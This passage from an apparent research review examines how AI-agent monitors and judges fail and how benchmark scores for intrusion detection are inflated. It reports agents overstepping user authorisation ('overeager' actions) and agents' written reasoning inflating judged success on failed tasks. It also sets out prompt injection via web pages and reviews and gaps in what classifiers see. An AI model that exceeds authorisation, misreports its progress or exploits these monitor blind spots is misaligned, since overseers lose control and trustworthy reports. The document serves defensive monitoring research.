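Persuasive text can't change the verdict of a program that compares a number with a limit, but it can change a language model's verdict, because the model may obey text that it should only examine. If instructions planted on a web page have misled the agent, a monitor that reads the same page is exposed to them too. The agent's own account of its actions can also sway a monitor.

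*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured the second problem with nine models that judged whether a web agent had completed its task. It kept the agent's actions and screenshots fixed and changed only the written reasoning, so that the agent sounded more successful than it was. One kind of change raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o judged successful from about 29% to 56%. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning cut the increase from 27 percentage points to 18. The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and some were much harder to mislead than others.

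Labelling text as untrusted isn't a dependable fix either. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tried presenting such text to an evaluating model as tool output and concluded that this simple wrapping isn't currently reliable.

A field that accepts only true or false avoids the problem differently, because it can hold a wrong answer but not an instruction.

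### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents built from a privileged and a quarantined model, as in Willison's design. The quarantined model may pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a predefined list.

They built three such agents. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how favourable it is and one for how relevant. For a calendar agent, it turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. For an agent that fixes software bugs, it reads the bug report and returns a category from a list of about 50, an estimate of the difficulty, and the files and line numbers that look suspicious.

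| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, typed values only | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary design | Attacks that succeeded, typed values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected from the design, since the planted instructions could not pass through the fields. The loss in usefulness depended on how well the necessary information fitted the fields. A time slot loses almost nothing when it becomes a choice from a list, but a bug report often explains the problem in ways that a category and a line number can't convey. The team also needed considerable trial and error to find suitable fields for the bug-fixing agent.

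False values can still get through. A hostile review might lead the quarantined model to return a score of 0 for a good product. The shopping agent limits the damage by using the median of the scores. If five reviews score 8, 9, 9, 8 and 0, the average is 6.8 but the median is still 8. The bug-fixing agent doesn't have a similar set of independent reports to combine. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists, because a long enough series of permitted values could encode text.

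*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) made the approach more flexible. Its software replaces the untrusted parts of a web page, such as comments and reviews, with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model any question about a hidden part, as long as it specifies the type of answer.

On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with the protection as without it, but the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. On the software platform GitLab, the agents completed most tasks, but not those whose answer was text, such as describing a feature a user had requested. Letting the quarantined model return text after the user had approved it restored the full completion rate, but made the protection depend on the user's attention.

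An attacker could still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, and Nikolić and colleagues consider this most serious when the agent must choose among several untrusted items. If the agent asks of each one, "Is this the issue the user meant?", a false "yes" makes it act on the wrong issue. They suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

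Both teams protected agents. A monitor that received only typed values should gain the same protection and be just as vulnerable to false values, but neither study tested one.

### The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used monitor that deliberately leaves out some text. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most of these approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which parts of the session the classifier reads.

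| Part of the session | Read by the classifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised |
| Tool calls, including full commands | Yes | They show what the agent is about to do |
| The agent's own messages | No | They could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action |
| Tool results | No | They are where hostile text enters the session |

The classifier reads the complete arguments, not just a name and a length, but its input leaves out the text most likely to mislead it. A separate check scans the tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to what the agent reads. Some actions never reach the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project.

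Anthropic tried two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't publish figures for either comparison.

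The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
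| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

More fields might not have prevented most of those misses. In most of the ones Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The input included both the request and the command, so in Gu and colleagues' terms this was a classification loss.

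Leaving out the tool results removes evidence that even a better classifier couldn't replace. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Similarly, in the email example, the manager named Dana but didn't give her address, which the agent found by searching the mailbox. The classifier would receive the request and the address, but not the search result that connects them. It might recognise an address at the accountant's firm, but it would have no direct evidence that the address was Dana's.

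A similar loss occurs when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's record shows the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's original request is still in the record.

Showing people the full command doesn't necessarily help them catch dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful in a test environment than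 they would be with their own files, but the decline suggests that a complete record helps little when its reader has stopped paying attention.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 720 attempted prompt injections per model, and none succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no approval checks.

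### What each restriction gives up

The agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, but it can also be the best evidence available. *Monitoring Monitorability* compared how well a GPT-5 monitor performed with different parts of an agent's output. The monitor's performance was middling with only the tool calls and final answers, significantly better with only the reasoning, and better still with the full output.

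That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the classifier did worse with more text, but the tasks differ. An agent's reasoning may reveal an intention that its actions don't, but an overeager agent believes its action is fine and explains why. In Anthropic's review of its security incidents, hiding the reasoning also helped a monitor with one model but would probably have hurt it with another.

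Judges can't be misled by reasoning they don't see, but when *Gaming the Judge* removed the agent's reasoning, the share of completed tasks that its judges recognised as complete fell by up to 13 percentage points. A monitor that looks for failures would raise false alarms on those tasks. *Gaming the Judge* concluded that the defences it tested mostly made the judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

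Jacob and colleagues also measured both sides of the trade-off. The clearest case is the bug-fixing agent, where attacks fell from 98.9% to zero but completed tasks fell by about a third. None of these studies quantifies privacy. Zavrak's comparison shows how much worse detection gets without the content, but not how much sensitive information a firm avoids storing, so it can't show whether the exchange is worthwhile.

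The loss may be smaller for agents that repeat the same work. Zavrak found that removing content and leaving only metadata lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.891 to 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks, but only from 0.992 to 0.898 when the training data included the same tasks. Zavrak treats the scores on familiar tasks as inflated, because the detector can memorise which tools belong to which task. A firm whose agents run the same few jobs every day might benefit from that memorisation, though it would lose the benefit whenever the jobs changed.

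### Keeping the text somewhere else

For production systems that handle a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the ordinary log. An engineer can then study the timing of calls without access to what customers wrote, while an investigator with permission can look up the full text. The software that uploads the content can also remove or alter parts of it first. This software should run even for operations that the operator's sampling settings drop from the log, so the separate store can be more complete than the log.

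An archive makes investigations like Anthropic's search of its old transcripts possible, but it doesn't help a monitor raise an alarm if the monitor reads only the ordinary records. In the email example, the investigator would find the outsider's address only after something else had prompted the search. OpenTelemetry also hasn't yet documented a common way to write the references, so a monitor built for one firm's archive may not work with another's.

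### Summaries and cheap first checks

A model can read the text and pass on a shorter version. Jacob and colleagues' review scores are an extreme example, as are Zavrak's embeddings, which often failed to reveal altered arguments. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors often did better with less text, and that in some settings they improved considerably when one model extracted passages for another to judge.

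A written summary is more readable than an embedding, but the summarising model has to read the hostile text, and if the text deceives the model, the summary can mislead the monitor too. The summary may also leave out a detail that seemed unimportant, such as the one unfamiliar address in a list of twenty.

Another way to limit reading is to run a quick check on every session and examine only the suspicious ones in full. Auto mode's two stages save computing time this way because the second runs only on flagged actions. But both stages read the same text, so they don't reduce how much the monitor receives.

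A first check based on metadata would limit how many attacks the whole system could catch. Suppose a firm used Abbasi and colleagues' simple detector, which caught 77.1% of attacks, for this check. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were attacks, a second reader would receive about 204 sessions instead of 1,000. Even if that reader never made a mistake, the system would miss almost 23% of the attacks, because the reader would never see their text. Durão and colleagues' two-stage search of web server logs has the same limit.

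The first check can lean towards flagging, as auto mode's does, but then the second reader receives more harmless sessions. If an attack has the same metadata as ordinary work, the first check can reliably catch it only by sending all work with that metadata for full reading.

### Fields computed next to the data

Software that already has access to the data can answer a specific question about it and pass on only the answer. Auto mode now does this when an agent is about to publish or share code. A command that sends code to a private repository, which may be routine, can look like one that sends the same code to a public repository, which may be a leak. The software tells these cases apart by looking up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, so the answer is one of a few values.

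The AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic added this field, along with the current state of the repository and rules about sensitive data. On attacks that Anthropic had not had access to, the updated classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes affected false alarms, or how much of the improvement came from the new fields rather than the rules.

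For the customer list, a field recording whether the firm has written to the recipient before would probably distinguish Dana from the outsider, without the monitor needing to read the address. But it wouldn't help with the supplier's price list, because the firm writes to Lee every week. A field recording whether the address appears in the manager's request would be false for both Dana and the outsider, since the manager gave only a name.

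Sometimes a crude description is enough to identify most kinds of untrusted content. Nikolić and colleagues asked a language model to find the untrusted parts of web pages after replacing all the text with its length. The model could still use the page's structure and the names of its components, such as "post-content". Compared with hand-made labels, it missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab. Planted text couldn't influence the labelling, because the model never read it. However, the security guarantee holds only if every element is labelled correctly, so a single missed comment box would let an attacker's text reach the agent.

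The reliability of a computed field also depends on who computes it. A firm can check its own list of past recipients, but if another company's server reports that a file is harmless, the monitor has no independent evidence that it is. The same problem applies to the hints that tools provide about themselves. If a language model computes the field from untrusted text, that text can still cause the model to give a wrong answer.

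## How far results from the three fields can be compared

Studies of tool calls, network traffic and system calls all report how well a detector performs with a given record. But their scores also depend on the test data, the labels and the counting method, which can change them as much as a missing field does.

### Tasks that appear in both training and test data

Zavrak provides the clearest demonstration, training the same type of neural network on RAS-Eval's tool calls with two ways of splitting the sessions into training and test data. A random split let sessions of the same task fall into both sets, while a task-disjoint split kept every test task out of training. The table gives the AUROC for each split.

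| Encoding | Random split | New tasks only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

A detector can score well without learning anything about attacks. Suppose a calendar task has 90 attacked sessions and 10 harmless ones, while a database task has 10 attacked sessions and 90 harmless ones. A detector that gives a high score to every session with the calendar tool and a low score to the rest reaches an AUROC of 0.90. It has learned only which task had more attacks in this data, so it would do no better than chance on a third task with an unfamiliar tool.

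RAS-Eval's 4,402 sessions come from only 80 tasks, and different tasks use different tools, so the tool names make a session's task easy to identify. They reveal little about the attack, so a random split improves results from metadata more than results from content.

Keeping the tasks separate still leaves some uncertainty in the score. Zavrak also tested one of the networks with five-fold cross-validation, which puts every task in the test data once, and its AUROC with content was 0.944 instead of 0.891. That difference is about twice the largest gap between the four neural architectures in the main comparison. A single split tests on only 16 of the 80 tasks, so its result may depend a lot on which 16 are chosen.

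### Attacks that stand out only in the test data

Artificial data can give detectors a similar advantage. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, examined simulated network traffic that many researchers had used to test detectors. They wrote a deliberately naive detector that reads one byte of each packet that opens a connection. It raises an alarm if the byte has a value that never occurred in training. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) and raised 43 false alarms. The best systems in the original evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

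The naive detector did so well because the simulated training traffic had only 29 outside client addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. Real traffic from a university server had 24,924. When Mahoney and Chan mixed this real traffic into the training and test data, the detector caught no attacks. LERAD, a more sophisticated detector that learns rules about addresses, ports and content, caught 30 attacks instead of 87. Mahoney and Chan judged that 49 of the 87 detections before mixing had a plausible basis, compared with 25 of the 30 after.

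Gu and colleagues used connection records from the previous year's evaluation, which also supplied the data for the 1999 KDD Cup, a machine learning competition. Mahoney and Chan didn't analyse that traffic, but if it has similar flaws, the measured representation capability of 0.964 overstates how well the same fields would separate attacks from harmless connections on a real network.

The system call studies also rest on narrow evidence. For example, the comparison between argument models and call sequences used only four programs from 1999, and the 500-character rule that detected the overlong arguments in that data closely resembles the one-byte detector.

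Newer data from whole computers has the same weakness. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned detectors with a list of the program names and paths that occurred in training. The list flags any process that isn't on it, so it would miss an attack that used only familiar programs. At thresholds set in advance, it still had a higher F1 score than every learned detector on all four main data sets. Its best F1 score was only 0.273, so it isn't a good detector either. But a test can't show that learning a program's behaviour is worthwhile if the list gets the highest score.

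*What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) traces the high scores on such data to artificial background activity, which makes harmless events easy to recognise, and to conspicuous attacks, which are easy to catch.

Guerra and colleagues also checked how often the descriptive fields, such as file paths and command lines, contained a value. They did 24% of the time in the Cadets data set and 87% of the time in Theia. In a third data set, FiveDirections, the raw logs had a command line for only 3.1% of processes. Two studies can therefore both report results "with arguments" even though most of the arguments are missing from one study's data.

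Guerra and colleagues' own, more elaborate model ranked attacks clearly better than the other learned detectors only on Theia, where its average precision was 0.551 and the next best was 0.088. That fits the idea that a powerful detector needs well-filled fields, but the data sets also differ in their attacks and workloads, so they don't attribute the gain to the fields alone.

### Flows with the wrong labels

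CICIDS2017, a widely used set of about 2.8 million network flows, has different problems, in how its flows were recorded and labelled. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that its recording software ended a flow as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending, although a connection closes only when both sides have done so. The leftover packets became separate flows, which made up 25.9% of the data set. The labels depended on addresses and times alone, so failed connections from an attacker's machine counted as attacks even if they carried no data.

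Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected versions.

| Type of traffic | Flows with this label, original | Flows with this label, corrected | F1 score, original | F1 score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
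| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| All traffic, weighted average | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the errors mostly lowered the scores. They also changed what the classifier learned, because it had partly recognised "botnet" traffic by its failed connections. The average hid all of this, since the common types of traffic dominate it. (The figure for cross-site scripting is very uncertain, because a quarter of 27 flows leaves about seven for testing.)

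The correction may not be complete. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks without the correct label.

### Alarms that count because they are near an attack

Provenance-based detectors have had some of the largest corrections. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes a manual search for the items that actually took part in each attack. Earlier studies had labelled thousands of items as malicious, often because they were within two links of an attack. The manual search found 41 to 123 per data set.

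*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) measured the effect of changing only the labels and the scoring rule, using the same 994 alarms that one detector, ThreaTrace, had raised on the Cadets data.

| Labels | Precision, exact matches only | Precision, with credit for nearby alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own | 0.7% | 93.8% |
| A narrower set | 0.9% | 3.7% |

Only seven of the 994 alarms were on items that ThreaTrace's own labels marked as malicious. The 93.8% comes from counting each alarm as a detection of every labelled item within two links, which produced 12,847 "detections". An analyst who checked each alarm would find a rate much closer to 0.7%. The narrower labels aren't necessarily right, and Moon and colleagues don't try to settle which labels to use.

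They also found that the released code of four detectors used the test labels to choose a threshold or a version of the trained model. They measured the effect of choosing a version this way with attack detection precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high if a detector finds part of every attack with few false alarms. Using the final version of each model instead lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33. For example, the detector Velox fell from 0.755 to 0.423 on the Theia data set. The order of the two detectors on each data set did not change, so a ranking can stay the same even if the scores are far too high.

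Bilot and Pasquier reported nearly perfect scores on Cadets for the detectors Velox and Orthrus, after tuning the settings and selecting the best models. Moon and colleagues averaged 40 training runs of each detector, without using test labels to choose among the runs, and got 0.18 for Velox and 0.28 for Orthrus. The settings weren't identical, so the selection may not explain the whole drop.

### Different units and different shares of attacks

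A "case" may be a single call in one study and a whole session in another. The share of cases that are attacks varies even more.

| Data | One case | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls tested by Yuan and colleagues | A call | 9% |
| CICIDS2017, original labels | A flow | 20% |
| Connection records used by Gu and colleagues, before they duplicated the harmless ones | A connection | 80% |
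| Cadets, ThreaTrace's labels | A process, file or connection | 3.6% |
| Cadets, the narrower labels | A process, file or connection | 0.01% |
| RAS-Eval | A session | 86% |

Precision and F1 depend on this share, so they can't be compared directly across the rows. AUROC doesn't depend on it, but can make a poor detector look good when attacks are rare. On one of Guerra and colleagues' data sets, a detector called Magic had an AUROC of 0.997, but its average precision was 0.006 and it detected no attacks at its chosen threshold.

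False positive rates also need converting to the same unit. Mutz and colleagues' best detector raised false alarms on 0.011% of system calls, while Zavrak's best tree-based method flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. If a session produced 1,000 monitored system calls and the errors were independent, the first detector would raise a false alarm in about 10% of harmless sessions. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but the two detectors are much closer than their published rates, which differ by a factor of several hundred.

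The unit also affects what counts as detecting an attack. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, counts an attack as detected after one correct alarm, however many packets the attack involved. Scoring each process is stricter. In Guerra and colleagues' test on Cadets, Velox had a precision of 88% but an F1 score of 0.007, so its alarms were usually right but it flagged fewer than 1% of the attack processes. Those alarms may be enough to alert an analyst, but not to show how far the attack spread.

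Even the amount of harmless data matters. Several provenance detectors set the threshold at the highest score in a set of harmless validation data. If that set has N items, and later harmless items come from the same distribution without ties, the probability that one of them exceeds the threshold is:

1 / (N + 1)

On 100,000 harmless test items, the same detector would produce about 100 false alarms on average with 999 validation items and about 10 with 9,999. When Moon and colleagues reduced the validation data for one trained model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to as many as 464.

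### Fixed attacks and unmonitored activity

Most of the detection rates from all three fields were measured on attacks prepared without reference to the detector under test. RAS-Eval's attacks, for instance, were already public when Zavrak used them. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often done worse against attacks that adapt to them. A rate from a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as a result for that set, and it isn't comparable with a rate from a test where the attacker could respond to the defence.

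Nearly all these tests also assume that the monitor receives a record of every action. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026 and reported gaps in what the system covered, so coverage needs testing as well as accuracy. If a monitor receives records of 80% of attacks and catches 90% of those, it catches 72% overall.

### What a fair comparison of encodings would require

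To isolate the effect of an encoding, researchers need to record a set of actions in full, convert the record into several encodings, and give each one to the same detector. The test tasks should not appear in the training data, and the labels, the unit of counting and the rule for setting the threshold should be the same for every encoding.

Zavrak's comparison of metadata and content meets most of these conditions, but it uses a single data set, in which every attack targeted the same language model. Fink and colleagues ran one detector on three encodings of the same traffic, which contained only one attack. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes a new tool that re-extracted flows from CICIDS2017's original packets. Every algorithm tested performed better on the new flows, but this improvement reflects the harm from faulty software more than the value of any one field.

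A single detector may suit one encoding better than another. Running the same few detectors on every encoding, with equal effort spent on tuning, would give a better idea of what detectors can find with each one. One of the detectors should be a trivial rule, such as Guerra and colleagues' list of familiar programs.

Researchers also have to check what input the detector receives. Velox was supposed to read only fixed attributes, such as a file's path. Moon and colleagues found a programming error that, for some items, multiplied the numbers representing these attributes by 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of incoming events in the current batch. A value of 1.0 became 2.0 with one incoming event and 1.5 with two, so the input carried information about activity that was not in any declared field. When the item's type was the only declared attribute, correcting the error lowered the score in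 every paired test on two data sets.

How a field is encoded can matter as much as which fields are chosen. On Cadets, the corrected Velox averaged 0.18 with word2vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. With a hierarchical hash of the file paths, it reached 1.00. Unlike Zavrak's hash of the arguments, a hierarchical hash can preserve the fact that two files share a directory. Cadets contains only three attacks, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that testing one encoding of a field is not enough to judge the field.

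Counting collisions directly would avoid having to choose a detector, but it would only work for fields whose values can repeat in a meaningful way. A timestamp or arbitrary call identifier makes every record unique, so the count would be zero even if the record contained nothing useful.

Comparing the three fields would require running an agent on the same harmless and attacked tasks while separate recorders capture its tool calls, system calls and network flows. Each detector would then give one verdict per session. Much of the software already exists, since AgentSight captures an agent's messages together with its system events.
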